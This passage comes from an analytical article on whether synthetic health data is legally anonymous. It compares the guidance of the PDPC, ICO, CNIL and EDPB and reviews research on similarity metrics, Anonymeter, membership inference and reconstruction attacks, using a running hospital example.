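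The PDPC accepts that an organisation may need its synthetic data supplier to assess the risk as well, and suggests a contract in which the supplier provides assurance that it has appropriate controls. This is a weak point in the PDPC's approach, because the supplier has a commercial interest in a good result. Some of the annex's methods also come from a company in this market, Betterdata.ai, so they are better read as examples than as methods the PDPC has certified.

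### The generative model as a separate risk

Betterdata.ai's two contributions are still of interest because they test the process that generates the data. In the first, the tester finds the most unusual records in the original dataset, leaves each out of training with 50% probability, and then uses the synthetic data to guess which of them the model was trained on. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a better result suggests leakage. In the second, the tester plants a small set of audit records in the training data, runs the whole process once and measures how close the synthetic records come to them. Both methods examine synthetic output, but they also require control over the training data, which someone who receives only a finished table does not have.

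The PDPC presents these methods as options. Its main concern about the model itself is security. It warns that an attacker could use a trained model to reconstruct parts of the original data, and recommends that organisations restrict and log access to the model and delete it securely when they no longer need it.

The PDPC also gives separate advice for losing the data and losing the model. If someone stole only the hospital's synthetic table, the hospital would investigate the cause and monitor for re-identification. If someone stole the model or its parameters, the hospital would also have to watch for successful reconstruction of patients' records, which would be easier for a thief who had the synthetic data too. If the hospital detected a reconstruction, it would have to assess whether the breach was notifiable. The PDPC thus recognises that the model can reveal more about patients than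 a table generated from it, but does not make the table's status depend on a test of the model.

The two authorities' positions compare as follows:

| Question | ICO (2023) | PDPC (revised 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Is synthetic data presumed anonymous? | No, it depends on what someone could infer from it | Generally not personal data, if good practice and a low assessed risk support this |
| What should the organisation assess? | The synthetic data, in its context of use | The synthetic dataset, with optional tests of the generation process |
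| Is membership inference named? | Yes, as a known attack | Yes, as part of the risk assessment |
| Is there a required numerical threshold? | No | No, though it lists figures that others use |

### Borrowed thresholds

A hospital that has measured its risk still has to decide whether the result is low enough. The PDPC says that there is no universally accepted threshold, and that some organisations borrow one from older work on de-identified data. The European Medicines Agency, which publishes clinical data on medicines, recommends a maximum risk of 0.09. Health Canada uses the same threshold, and the international standard ISO/IEC 27559 lists example thresholds in a range that includes it.

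The PDPC cautions that the calculation for de-identified data is very different from the one for synthetic data, so the same number need not mean the same thing. For de-identified data, the calculation usually estimates how likely an attacker is to match a real record to the right person, but a synthetic table may have no such record to match. Khaled El Emam of the University of Ottawa, who contributed another of the annex's approaches, instead estimates how likely an attacker is to learn something new about a person from a synthetic record that looks like them. He often uses 0.09 as the limit for that estimate. For membership inference, he uses a different scale, which measures how much better an attacker does than naive guessing, with a typical limit of 0.2.

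These are conventions, and nothing in EU law ties them to the GDPR's standard. It is unclear whether an authority that requires an "insignificant" likelihood of identification would accept 9%, even though that figure comes from the Medicines Agency, an EU body. The EDPB's draft also requires the risk to be insignificant for every individual, which an average of 9% would not show.

In its contribution to the guide, Singapore's science agency, A*STAR, advises organisations to choose the acceptable risk threshold before generating the data. It says that an organisation that chooses the threshold after measuring the risk has "considerable latitude in justifying one's product". For example, the hospital could measure a risk of 0.12 and then justify a limit of 0.15 so that its data passes.

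An industry group convened by the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE has reached a similar position on thresholds. Its white paper, *Toward Practical Anonymity* (Boudewijn, Coyle and colleagues, 2025), found no universal standard for deciding when a synthetic dataset is anonymous and no universal threshold on any risk metric, because data and uses vary too much. Boudewijn and colleagues think an organisation can still demonstrate practical anonymity case by case, but they accept that some risk always remains and that whether it is small enough is a judgement call. They recommend starting work on a formal standard. The white paper is not one, so several vendors' claims of compliance rest on standards that nobody has yet written for synthetic data.

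### What the CNIL reviewed when it looked at Anonymeter

Vendors and users sometimes say that the CNIL has approved a solution. One such claim concerns Anonymeter, a free software tool from the synthetic data company Statice. Giomi, Boenisch and colleagues (2022) introduced it as a framework for measuring the privacy risks of anonymised tables. It runs simulated attacks against a dataset to score the three risks from the 2014 European opinion. It needs only the dataset the generator produced, so the same test works for any generation method.

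The CNIL gave its opinion on Anonymeter in 2023. *Anonymeter Privacy risk evaluation*, documentation from the Taiwanese cybersecurity institute NICS, describes this as an "endorsement". But in a passage of its letter reproduced in *Privacy risk from synthetic data* (2024), the CNIL wrote that the anonymity of synthetic data has to be determined separately for each generated dataset and "should therefore not be assumed from analyses performed on ..." from the same provider or tool.

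The CNIL reviewed Anonymeter as a way of measuring risk, and did not rule that any dataset measured with it was anonymous. If the hospital ran Anonymeter and got low scores, it could use them as evidence in its own assessment, but it would still have to show that the remaining risk was insignificant. The CNIL also told Statice to explain how to use the tool and interpret its results, for example through tutorials and thresholds.

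Another difficulty in using Anonymeter on a particular release is that, as *Privacy risk from synthetic data* points out, its published results are averages. They treat each column in turn as the secret to guess, and a random selection of the others as what the attacker already knows. In the hospital's table, that would mix attempts to guess a patient's sex from the diagnosis with attempts to guess the diagnosis from age, district and sex. Only the second kind is likely to worry a patient, and a low average could hide how often it succeeds. The paper suggests that such results may be more useful for comparing ways of generating synthetic data than for deciding whether to release one dataset. If so, a hospital would need to choose its own target columns and assumptions about what an attacker knows before the scores could support the case-by-case judgement that the CNIL requires.

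The CNIL's insistence on testing each dataset made sense for a hospital that generated one table and deleted the model. It is harder to apply if researchers can generate new tables regularly. Read strictly, the letter would require a separate assessment of each table, including those the hospital has never seen. The CNIL has since taken a different starting point for AI models. *PANAME*, its announcement of a project on privacy auditing, says that treating a model trained on personal data as outside the GDPR's scope very often requires an analysis showing that the model resists privacy attacks.

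### The avatar method and the vendor's account of it

The second claim of CNIL approval concerns the "avatar" method of Octopize, a company in Nantes. Octopize's slide deck *Anonymization without compromise* (2021) explains the method. The software places patients in a mathematical space according to their characteristics, so that similar patients lie close together. For each patient, it finds a chosen number of nearest neighbours, five in the slides' illustration. It then computes a new record, called the patient's avatar, from those neighbours using random weights.

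Every avatar therefore starts from one real person's record, unlike a row that the hospital samples from a generative model. The blending is meant to protect privacy. Octopize illustrates this with a diagram in which the avatar closest to "you" is not the one computed from your record, so an attacker who looked for the nearest match would choose the wrong one. The 34-year-old woman would be a harder test than most patients, because even her five nearest neighbours would differ from her a good deal. Her avatar might look nothing like her, which would protect her but make the avatar useless for studying her disorder.

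Octopize has described the CNIL's role in different ways. In the 2021 slides, it wrote that the CNIL had evaluated the method and that "no obstacle" had arisen to "the compliance demonstration". Next to this, it listed singling out, linkability and inference, each marked "No". According to the company profile at the end of a press release by the Health Data Hub (2022), France's public platform for health data, the CNIL "attested" the method's compliance in June 2020. On its website, Octopize now advertises the software as GDPR-compliant and "successfully evaluated by the CNIL".

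The first version is the most modest and probably the safest to rely on. In it, the CNIL found no obstacle to demonstrating compliance, which leaves the customer to demonstrate it with its own data. "Attested" suggests that the CNIL had already settled the question. These accounts come from the company that sells the method, and the slides do not reproduce the CNIL's assessment or identify any dataset it examined. They are evidence that the CNIL reviewed the method, but they are weak evidence of what it concluded and no evidence that a particular set of avatars is anonymous.

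The stronger claim has nevertheless spread beyond the company's marketing. In a conference paper on synthetic medical data, Benoist (2024), a researcher at Limoges university hospital, says the avatar algorithm is recognised as compliant for anonymisation. Under the approach in the CNIL's later letter on Anonymeter, a hospital using the software would still have to assess the dataset it produced, because good results for another hospital's avatars would not carry over to its own. A hospital that read Benoist's description might reasonably think that using the software was enough.

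### Enforcement decisions on real records leave the question open

An enforcement decision would show more clearly than guidance what evidence an authority expects, but the Danish taxi case and the French decisions on IQVIA and GERS do not show this for synthetic data. An authority examining a fully synthetic dataset would have to show, for instance, that the model had memorised a patient or that an attacker could infer who was in the original dataset.

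A European company in such a case could not rely on Singapore's conditional presumption. It would have to meet the general test for anonymous data. The EDPB proposes three criteria for this test in its 2026 draft: "No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference".

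## What do privacy tests on a single synthetic dataset measure, and what do they miss?

The PDPC describes two kinds of test, similarity metrics and simulated attacks. Both need the original records, so the hospital can run them but the researchers who receive its table cannot.

### Three similarity metrics

*The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) reviewed the public claims of twelve synthetic data vendors and found that they mostly rely on three similarity metrics. All three require splitting the real data before training. Suppose the hospital randomly divides its 8,000 patient records into two halves, trains the generative model on one half and holds back the other. It then generates 4,000 synthetic rows. The model was not trained on the held-out records, so their similarity to the training records shows how closely two groups of patients resemble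 each other by chance. To pass, the synthetic rows must be no closer to the training records than the held-out records are.

Identical match share is the percentage of synthetic rows that exactly copy a training record. If 12 of the 4,000 held-out patients happen to match a training patient in every column, their share is 0.3%, and the synthetic table passes if its share is no higher.

Distance to closest record also accounts for near copies. For each synthetic row, the hospital finds the most similar training record and measures how far apart the two are, for instance by counting the columns in which they differ. It takes the 5th percentile of the 4,000 distances, roughly the 200th smallest, then repeats the calculation for the held-out patients. The synthetic table passes if its 5th percentile is at least as large as theirs.

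The nearest neighbour distance ratio divides a synthetic row's distance to the closest training record by its distance to the second closest. It is meant to give unusual people extra protection. A synthetic row might lie 0.2 from the record of one man with a hip fracture and 0.25 from another's, a ratio of 0.8. A row that lies 0.2 from the 34-year-old woman's record might lie 4 from anyone else's, a ratio of 0.05, which suggests that the model has copied her record in particular. The hospital again compares 5th percentiles, and the synthetic table passes if its figure is no lower than the held-out data's.

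The vendor Mostly AI has described data that passes all three tests as "truly anonymous". Ganev and De Cristofaro adopted the company's pass rule for their experiments.

### How a leaking table can pass

Suppose the synthetic table is an exact copy of the 4,000 held-out records. Its share of identical matches with the training records is then 0.3%, the same as the held-out share, and its distances and ratios also match those of the held-out records. The pass rule allows ties, so the table passes all three tests, even though publishing it would disclose the complete records of half the hospital's patients.

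A model trained only on the other half would not realistically produce this table, and the hospital could catch the problem by also comparing the synthetic rows with the held-out ones. In their 2026 paper, Ganev and De Cristofaro accept that such examples are extreme and liken them to the small tests programmers use to check software.

Their other counterexample shows a weakness that is harder to fix. It uses ten training records and ten held-out records, each a point on a plane. The synthetic data contains slightly altered copies of the three most unusual training points, plus 70 copies of a point at the centre. No row exactly matches a training record. The three near copies make up about 4% of the 73 rows, so the 5th percentile falls among the 70 harmless central copies. The data therefore passes every test, even though it reveals the three people who most need protection.

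The same thing could happen to the 34-year-old woman without any padding. Once a synthetic row is among the 200 closest to a training record, moving it even closer does not change the 200th smallest distance, so the model could reproduce her record almost perfectly without changing the score.

*Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) similarly objects that distance to closest record averages over people, although privacy depends on the worst case. It adds that the metric can also exaggerate the risk. Where real records cluster tightly, a synthetic row may lie very close to a patient's record, but it would have been just as close if the hospital had never treated that patient. Comparison with held-out records should partly correct for this, since those records cluster too.

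Some vendors also delete synthetic rows that are too close to a training record, but this can expose the record. When Ganev and De Cristofaro applied such a filter to 100,000 datasets of points on a plane, the deletions left visible holes that showed where the unusual training points were. Looking for holes does not work on tables with many columns unless the attacker targets particular records.

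### Ordinary generators also produce leaking tables that pass

Contrived examples cannot show how often this happens in practice, so Yao, Krčo and colleagues (*The DCR Delusion*, 2025) generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets with three established generators. IndHist samples each column independently, BayNet learns how columns are related, and CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other. The original records came from the Adult dataset (a widely used extract from the 1994 US census), a Portuguese bank and the 2011 census of England and Wales.

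In seven of the nine combinations of generator and data, every synthetic dataset passed all three similarity tests. The most failures came from BayNet on the British census data, where 12% of datasets failed at least one test.

The researchers then ran membership inference attacks against 100 people in each combination, chosen because their records looked vulnerable. They scored each attack by its AUC, which measures how well it separates datasets whose generator was trained on the person's record from those whose generator was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In most combinations, the attack scored at least 0.6 against a significant fraction of the targets and at least 0.8 against some. For BayNet on the census data, the attack worked just as well on the datasets that had passed as on the full set.

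Choosing vulnerable targets could make the problem look more common than it is, so for BayNet on the Adult data, Yao and colleagues ran the attack on all 1,000 people in the training set. It scored at least 0.6 against 200 of them and at least 0.8 against 54, although every dataset had passed the privacy tests. No dataset failed when they moved the cut-off for distance to closest record anywhere between the lowest value and the 10th percentile.

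The most exposed person in these experiments shows why distance can be the wrong thing to measure. Only one record in the Adult data gives "Holland-Netherlands" as the native country. The value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets CTGAN produced after training on that record, and in none of those it produced after training without it. Its presence therefore reveals that this person was in the original dataset. But country is only one column among many, so the synthetic rows containing the value were not the closest to the person's record. If the 34-year-old were the hospital's only patient from her coastal district, a synthetic row for a 70-year-old man from that district could likewise reveal that she was in the original data.

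Yao and colleagues found similar leaks in two newer generators, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, which are diffusion models that turn random noise into records step by step. All 20 datasets passed the distance test, but an attacker who could not inspect the model identified more than 5% of the tested training records in most of them, and more than 10% in some, without wrongly flagging anyone.

Researchers also rank generators by average distance, assuming that a larger distance means better privacy. For the diffusion models, the correlation between average distance and attack success ranged from -0.03 to 0.47. The highest correlation contradicts the assumption, because datasets with larger average distances tended to be easier to attack. Each correlation is based on only ten datasets, so this is weak evidence, but there is no sign that the ranking works.

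These attackers had far more than a finished table. The researchers trained 1,000 models on similar data for every person they targeted in attacks on the three older generators. The results are good evidence that tables that pass the privacy tests contain information about individuals, but weaker evidence that an ordinary recipient could extract it. The Dutch record is an exception, because anyone who knew it was unique could simply look for the country.

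### Anonymeter plays the attacker

Anonymeter, the tool the CNIL reviewed in 2023, runs one attack for each risk in the 2014 European opinion. Giomi and colleagues designed each attack to make many guesses, which the tool can check against the original records.

In the singling-out attack, the attacker looks for values, or combinations of values, that occur only once in the synthetic table, and guesses that exactly one training patient fits the same description, such as a woman from the coastal district who stayed at least 60 nights. In the linkability attack, the attacker has two files about the same people, one with age, sex and district and the other with diagnosis and length of stay. For each person, the attacker finds the synthetic row closest to each half of the record. If both halves lead to the same row, the attacker has linked them. In the inference attack, the attacker uses what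 they know about a patient to find the closest synthetic row and copies the missing value from it, for example the diagnosis.

Anonymeter uses the kind of baseline that the PDPC recommends, repeating each attack on a control group of held-out patients. It reports the excess success against training patients, scaled by the most that a perfect attacker could have gained:

Risk = (success on training records − success on controls) ÷ (1 − success on controls)

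Suppose the attack guesses the right diagnosis for 30% of the training patients and 20% of the controls, an excess of 10 percentage points. A perfect attack would have beaten the control result by 80 points, so the risk is 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%. If the success rates were 90% and 80%, the same excess would give a risk of 50%, because a perfect attack could have gained only 20 points. The score therefore measures the attack's excess as a share of the largest possible excess. This differs from the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, which is 30% in the first case, and the difference matters when comparing the score with a threshold such as 0.09.

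Anonymeter also compares each attack with random guessing. If the attack does no better, the tool treats the result as invalid, so a badly designed attack cannot produce a reassuring score of zero.

To check whether the scores reflect actual leaks, Giomi and colleagues planted some. They took real records that no model had trained on, presented them as synthetic data and replaced a known fraction with training records. They did this with the Adult data, hospital discharge records from Texas and the 1940 US census. With no leak, the reported risks were close to zero. The risks rose in proportion to the leak and usually matched it once the attacker knew 10 to 20 columns. The main exception was linkability, which stayed at or below 20% on the Adult data even when a large share of the records had leaked.

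The researchers then tested synthetic data from CTGAN, with and without differential privacy. The average risks were low:

| Original data | Differential privacy? | Singling out | Linkability | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No | 5.48% | 0.12% | 1.61% |
| Adult | Yes | 4.41% | 0.07% | 1.06% |
| Texas hospitals | No | 0.28% | 0.09% | 0.98% |
| Texas hospitals | Yes | 0.49% | 0.07% | 0.95% |
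| 1940 US census | No | 0.42% | 0.29% | 2.86% |
| 1940 US census | Yes | 0.33% | 0.06% | 1.31% |

Giomi and colleagues conclude that synthetic data does not preserve one-to-one links between records. Ganev and De Cristofaro think the linkability attack is simply weak, and cite later work in which its score barely registered leakage from generators that were clearly not private. The results with planted leaks in the Adult data support their view. The test missed most of the planted leakage, so a low score on another dataset is weak evidence that the dataset is private.

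The other two scores also need careful interpretation. Giomi and colleagues describe all such results as lower bounds, since a better attack might find more. Anonymeter also picks its targets at random. Giomi and colleagues used 2,000 guesses per attack, so one more correct guess, about the 34-year-old woman, would raise the success rate by only 0.05 percentage points. Like GovTech, they suggest aiming the attacks at high-risk people instead.

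### Publishing the scores can leak the records

Customers want proof of privacy, so several vendors let them run the similarity metrics on each new dataset and see the scores. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed that these scores can expose training records, because the software computes them directly from those records and adds no noise.

Their simplest attack takes two requests. The attacker submits a synthetic dataset and notes the identical match share, then adds the target's record to the dataset and submits it again. If the number of matches goes up, the target was in the training data. The attack worked perfectly against five generators and took less than a second. Conventional membership inference attacks on the same target mostly scored below 0.66 AUC and could take more than 100 hours. To learn an unknown diagnosis, the attacker submits one version of the record for each possible diagnosis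 and checks which one matches.

A longer attack, ReconSyn, recovers whole records without starting from a known person. The attacker draws synthetic rows, picks out the unusual ones and uses the metrics to find how far each is from its nearest training record. The metrics score whole datasets, but the attacker can isolate one row by submitting it with many copies of another row whose distance is already known. If the row is close to a training record but not identical, the attacker changes one column at a time until the distance reaches zero.

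ReconSyn recovered between 78% and 100% of the unusual training records, depending on the generator and dataset. When the generator was trained with differential privacy on a small version of the Adult data, the attack still recovered more than 95% of these records, because the noise protected the model but not the metric scores. It also recovered about 79% of all training records when the generator only picked values at random for each column. That generator had memorised nothing, so the leak must have come from the metrics.

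These findings matter most for a hospital that lets outsiders query both its model and its metrics. They say much less about a single table. When Ganev and De Cristofaro allowed only one dataset and one set of scores, the attack recovered 8% to 17% of the unusual records in the small Adult data, and at most about a third of its guesses were right. On the other datasets it recovered none. A hospital can avoid even this risk by keeping the scores to itself, although recipients would then have to take its word that the table passed. (Ganev worked for Hazy, a synthetic data vendor, when he did this research.)

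### What the cheap tests are good for

Similarity metrics do better in Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, first released in December 2025. Five of its nine authors work for Aindo, a vendor that uses such metrics. The researchers deliberately made synthetic data riskier and checked which tests detected the change, using the same three data sources as Giomi and colleagues.

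In one experiment they planted training records in the data, and distance to closest record rose from about 0 to 1 as the leak grew from nothing to the whole training set. In a more realistic one, they overtrained a generator called RealTabFormer until its error on unseen records was twice the minimum. The scores before and after overtraining were:

| Test | Adult | Texas hospitals | 1940 US census |
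|---|---|---|---|
| Identical match share | 0.00 to 0.87 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.94 |
| Distance to closest record | 0.00 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.48 | 0.00 to 0.57 |
| Anonymeter singling out | 0.03 to 0.76 | 0.03 to 0.67 | 0.03 to 0.79 |
| Anonymeter linkability | 0.00 to 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.38 | 0.00 to 0.29 |

The scales differ, so only the size of each change is informative. Distance to closest record changed clearly on all three datasets, consistent with the simulated attacks. Identical match share barely revealed the problem in the Texas data, so a hospital that checked only for exact copies would have been falsely reassured. Presumably the overtrained model produced near copies there and few exact ones.

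The distance metric was also faster, taking between 7 seconds and about two minutes, while Anonymeter's inference attack took up to 27 minutes. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues argue that if the tests agree this closely, the simple metrics are preferable because they are faster and more stable. They restricted the comparison to attacks that use only released data, reasoning that attackers in practice rarely have the generator access that stronger attacks require.

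This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues because the two studies looked for different kinds of leak. Planting records or overtraining a model affects a large part of the synthetic table, which shifts the 5th percentile. Yao and colleagues trained their generators normally and looked for individuals who remained exposed. A metric that detects widespread copying well can still miss one exposed patient in a thousand.

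The metrics are therefore a sensible first check for a hospital that releases one table, deletes the model and publishes no scores. A clear failure is a good reason to withhold the table. A pass is much less informative, especially if the hospital had to draw several tables to get one. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that results can vary widely between datasets drawn from the same model, so repeated attempts may produce a pass by luck.

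Even the metrics' defenders do not recommend relying on them alone. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues call for several tests suited to the context, and say that claims of anonymity need evidence that none of these tests detects leakage about identifiable people. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, quoted by Ganev and De Cristofaro, also warns that distance-based metrics alone are "known to be ineffective at protecting all privacy concerns", and recommends membership inference attacks to find data that needs more protection.

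## Why assess the generative model instead of the dataset?

Similarity metrics and Anonymeter both score one table. That makes sense if the hospital publishes only a single table. But if researchers can draw a new table whenever they need one, the score applies to a table that most of them will never use. Ganev and De Cristofaro therefore argue that an assessment should focus on the trained model and, through it, on all the datasets it could produce.

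### The argument for testing the model

The argument for assessing the model starts from the fact that vendors increasingly let customers use it directly. Some products also let customers retrain or adapt it. Even a vendor that starts from a large pre-trained model often has to train it further on the customer's sensitive records, because public data may not resemble them. A test of one table covers only a small sample of what such a customer gets.

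With older anonymisation techniques, an assessor could compare each altered row with the real one it came from. But it is unclear how much of the original table a generative model has retained, and one synthetic table reveals only some of what the model could disclose.

Suppose the hospital's model has memorised the record of the 34-year-old woman from the coastal district, and on average one synthetic row in 800,000 is a near copy of it. A table has 8,000 rows, so about one table in a hundred contains a copy. The hospital generates a table, finds nothing that resembles her record and publishes it. It may be right about this table, but it has learned very little about the model, because about 99 in 100 of the model's tables contain no copy. If researchers then generate 100 tables of their own, the chance that at least one contains a copy is about 63%, and with 500 tables it is over 99%.

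They could find the near copy much faster by requesting only patients under 40 with a metabolic disorder. If one row in 2,000 describes such a patient, about one in 400 of those rows is the near copy. A table of 8,000 such rows would contain about 20 copies, and 20 almost identical patients with 61-night stays would be hard to miss. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe this kind of attack, in which someone queries a model repeatedly and looks for output that is unusually specific or keeps recurring.

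The hospital could test every table before releasing it, but the tables may be unsafe together even if each is safe on its own. For instance, each table gives a slightly noisy estimate of how often the model produces patients from the coastal district, and averaging a hundred tables removes most of the noise. Similarity metrics don't account for this, because the hundredth table only has to pass the same test as the first. The EDPB notes in its 2026 draft that attempts to extract individual records from aggregate data often combine several datasets, especially ones produced from the same original data.

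Even in a single table, a synthetic row may match the woman's record either because the model memorised the record, in which case it would keep producing the row, or by chance. The row is identical in both cases, so an assessor can tell them apart only by examining the process that produced it. Ganev and De Cristofaro adopt the view of the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim and colleagues that privacy is a property of a computation, not of its output. Differential privacy follows this principle because noise added during training limits what any later sample can reveal.

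To make the assessment practical, Ganev and De Cristofaro match each risk in the 2014 European opinion with an attack on the model:

| Risk | Attack | What success would mean for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Differencing (comparing the model's behaviour with and without one record) | The model behaves noticeably differently if her record is in the original dataset |
| Linkability | Membership inference | An attacker can tell that her record was in the original dataset |
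| Inference | Attribute inference | An attacker can work out her diagnosis more reliably than if she had not been in the original dataset |

They also recommend testing whether an attacker can reconstruct whole records, which would bear on all three risks. The attack used to test linkability matches its risk least closely, because the 2014 opinion was concerned with joining two records about one person, whereas membership inference connects a known person to the original dataset. Ganev and De Cristofaro accept that membership inference is only a proxy for linkability, and that a model that resists these attacks could still pose some forms of the three risks. They set no success rate above which a model stops being anonymous.

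### Models with room for the whole table

How much a model can memorise depends partly on its size. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre argued in a 2024 report, quoted by Ganev and De Cristofaro, that synthesis makes attacks "virtually impossible" because it reduces the original data to a limited set of parameters, leaving no original observations to identify.

This reasoning breaks down if the model is larger than the data. Fabio Ricciato (2024), in *A Cautionary Reflection on (Pseudo-)Synthetic Data from Deep Learning on Personal Data*, contrasts two kinds of model. Classical models are much smaller than their training data, so they can learn general patterns but cannot store the data itself. Deep learning models are often much larger than their training data and can do both. The hospital's table has 8,000 rows and six columns, or 48,000 values. A neural network with a million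 parameters would have about 20 parameters for each value. (Ricciato works at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, but his slides give his own views.)

Ricciato also argues that synthetic rows can expose people without resembling them. A tiny example shows how. Suppose the original dataset contains only two patients, the woman aged 34 who stayed 61 nights and a man aged 74 who stayed 21. The model is the straight line that passes through both:

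Nights = 95 − age

The hospital uses the model to generate two synthetic patients, one aged 44 who stayed 51 nights and one aged 84 who stayed 11. Neither is a close match for a real patient. But two points determine a straight line, so anyone who knows that the model is a line can recover it from the synthetic rows. Someone who also knows that the woman is in the data and is 34 can calculate that she stayed 95 − 34 = 61 nights. They can also tell that a 50-year-old who stayed 20 nights was not in the original dataset, because that patient is not on the line. And if they know that the hospital made each synthetic patient ten years older than a real one, they can recover both original records exactly.

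More generally, an attacker who knows or can guess a model's general form may be able to recover the model from as many synthetic points as it has adjustable parameters. Ricciato calls a generation method that allows such recovery "privacy-deceptive coding". A dishonest developer could design one deliberately, but Ricciato worries more that a neural network could learn one by accident while its developers were trying to make the data more useful, and that they would not notice because they cannot interpret what the network has learned.

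He doubts that keeping the model's details secret is enough protection. He compares it to encrypting data with a cipher of unknown strength, and notes that analysts have broken weak ciphers before, including one used in early versions of the GSM mobile phone standard. He concludes that, as a precaution, synthetic data from deep learning models trained on personal data should count as personal data.

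The argument shows what could happen, but Ricciato reports no experiment in which a network learned such a code. The argument is also weaker for one table than for many. Recovering a million-parameter model by this method would require a million points, far more than a table of 8,000 rows provides, although partial leaks would still be possible. Researchers who can draw as many tables as they like could get a million rows from 125 of them.

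A small model isn't automatically safe either. A model that stores only the number of patients from each district is tiny, but it would still reveal that the original dataset included someone from the coastal district. Ricciato suggests keeping a model's capacity well below the size of its training data, but he says it is an open research question how to measure "size" in this sense. A related discussion paper from Statistics Netherlands, CBS (2026), places synthetic data techniques on a spectrum of utility and privacy according to how much detail the model captures from the original data.

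The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which covers AI models trained on personal data, cites Ricciato's slides. The EDPB says a controller's documentation should ideally include the ratio of training data to parameters and an analysis of how that ratio affects the model. It tells authorities to judge each model case by case and does not adopt Ricciato's precautionary presumption.

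### What a verdict on the model means for its data

If the hospital could show that nobody can learn anything about an individual patient from its model, the same would be true of any table generated only from that model. Anyone with the model could generate the table themselves, so they could not learn anything from the table that they could not learn from the model. A favourable assessment of the model would therefore cover every such table, including those the hospital never sees.

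This holds only if the hospital does not use the original records again after training. If it generates several tables and picks the one that scores best against the real patients, or deletes rows that are too close to them, the released table depends on the original records as well as on the model. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed in experiments with filters that such deletions can themselves reveal where unusual records lie.

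The assessment must also consider who will receive the table. The EDPB accepts that an authority might reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, because outsiders may have other means of identifying people. If the hospital's model counts as anonymous only because a few employees have access to it, that conclusion does not apply to a table published online, because its readers might include the woman's former employer, who knows how long she was away.

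Even if the model is found not to be anonymous, a particular release from it might be. A model that has memorised the woman's record will still produce many tables that do not contain a copy of it. The hospital could also draw 8,000 rows and release only the age and sex columns, or publish a single average. It would have to assess the particular release, and checking for near copies would not be enough, because a rare value such as the name of the woman's district can reveal that she was in the original dataset.

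Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that, without additional privacy protection, neither generative models nor their synthetic data should count as sufficiently anonymised. This is a sensible starting point, because the controller has to prove its claim of anonymity. But the fact that the models can leak does not prove that every synthetic table is insufficiently anonymised.

### Objections to testing the model

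A lawyer might object that the GDPR applies to information, and that whether information is personal depends on who holds it. A researcher who receives one table does not hold the model. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, a controller need not assess whether data is anonymous for someone who cannot access it, has no meaningful connection to anyone who can, and is unlikely to receive it. By analogy, a model that the researcher can never access should not affect the status of the table.

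However, the EDPB's 2024 opinion says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the parameters look nothing like the original records. The hospital therefore needs to assess whether the model is anonymous with respect to anyone who holds it. It also needs to consider the model when it assesses a table for researchers who can query the model, since their queries are a means of identifying patients. The objection holds only for recipients who have no realistic way of reaching the model, directly or through someone else.

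A hospital that draws one table and then deletes the model seems to be in that position, because nobody can query the model anymore. But a hospital that expects to need more tables will probably keep the model, and someone could steal it. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB tells authorities to consider unintended disclosure of a model. In an example in the 2026 draft, a research institute with strong security still assumes that its table might leak over a long period through human error or hacking. The EDPB also says that a security incident may require an organisation to reassess anonymity if its original assessment relied on certain information staying confidential. If the hospital's table is anonymous only because nobody outside has the model, the model's theft could change the table's status.

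Even deleting the model does not prevent repeated releases, because the hospital still has the original records. It might train a new model every year and publish one table from each. A patient whose record stays in the training data would then be exposed through several tables, which a recipient could combine. To judge that risk, the hospital would need to know how much each training run leaks, which it can test before deleting the model.

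Tests of the model may also exaggerate the danger of a single release. Hafner and Sun (2024), in *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models*, point out that the attacks usually assume an attacker who can generate synthetic data of any size and train new models with the same architecture. Both assumptions may be unrealistic if the hospital releases only one table and does not disclose how it trained the model. Hafner and Sun knew of only one study that had considered an attacker without query access to the model. Ganev and De Cristofaro similarly concede that, in white-box tests of differentially private models, researchers may have to train the model on just two or three records plus a very unusual target to bring measured leakage close to the theoretical maximum.

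A hospital can test its model without assuming that an attacker has access to it. It could generate 1,000 synthetic tables from the model, give them to a simulated attacker one at a time and record how often the attack succeeds. This would measure the risk of releasing one table chosen at random, which a test of a single table cannot do. Ganev and De Cristofaro list two attacks that need only released data and some side information. In one, the attacker knows part of the original records and can in some cases predict an unknown attribute with up to 95% probability. The EDPB's 2024 opinion also allows different levels of testing for different contexts, although it says that an assessment should consider direct access to the model.

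Computing time is a harder problem to solve. In their attacks on the older generators, Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 models for every person they targeted. At ten minutes per model, that would take the hospital about a week for one patient and about 150 years for all 8,000 on one machine. Hafner and Sun explain that using one attack for every patient takes less computation but measures only the average risk. They found that tests of whether a privacy-preserving training algorithm works correctly remain feasible with millions of records. However, these tests often assume an unrealistically powerful attacker, so hospitals with large datasets may have to choose between a realistic test and a feasible one.

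The hospital could reduce the cost by attacking only the records that look most exposed, though it might choose the wrong ones. It would also pay for the test only once per model, whereas it would have to pay to test each table it releases. Testing the model is therefore attractive for a hospital that offers unlimited sampling, but a hospital that releases a single table may find the extra expense hard to justify unless the records are especially sensitive.

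### Where legal scholars stand

According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, legal scholars have mostly debated whether synthetic data is personal data at all, and have paid little attention to privacy attacks or to how customers now use generative models. At one end of the debate, Maria Batista of the NOVA School of Law argued in 2023 that synthetic data should be regarded as anonymous. If all synthetic data were anonymous, the hospital would not need to test its table or its model. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the evidence that models can reproduce real records.

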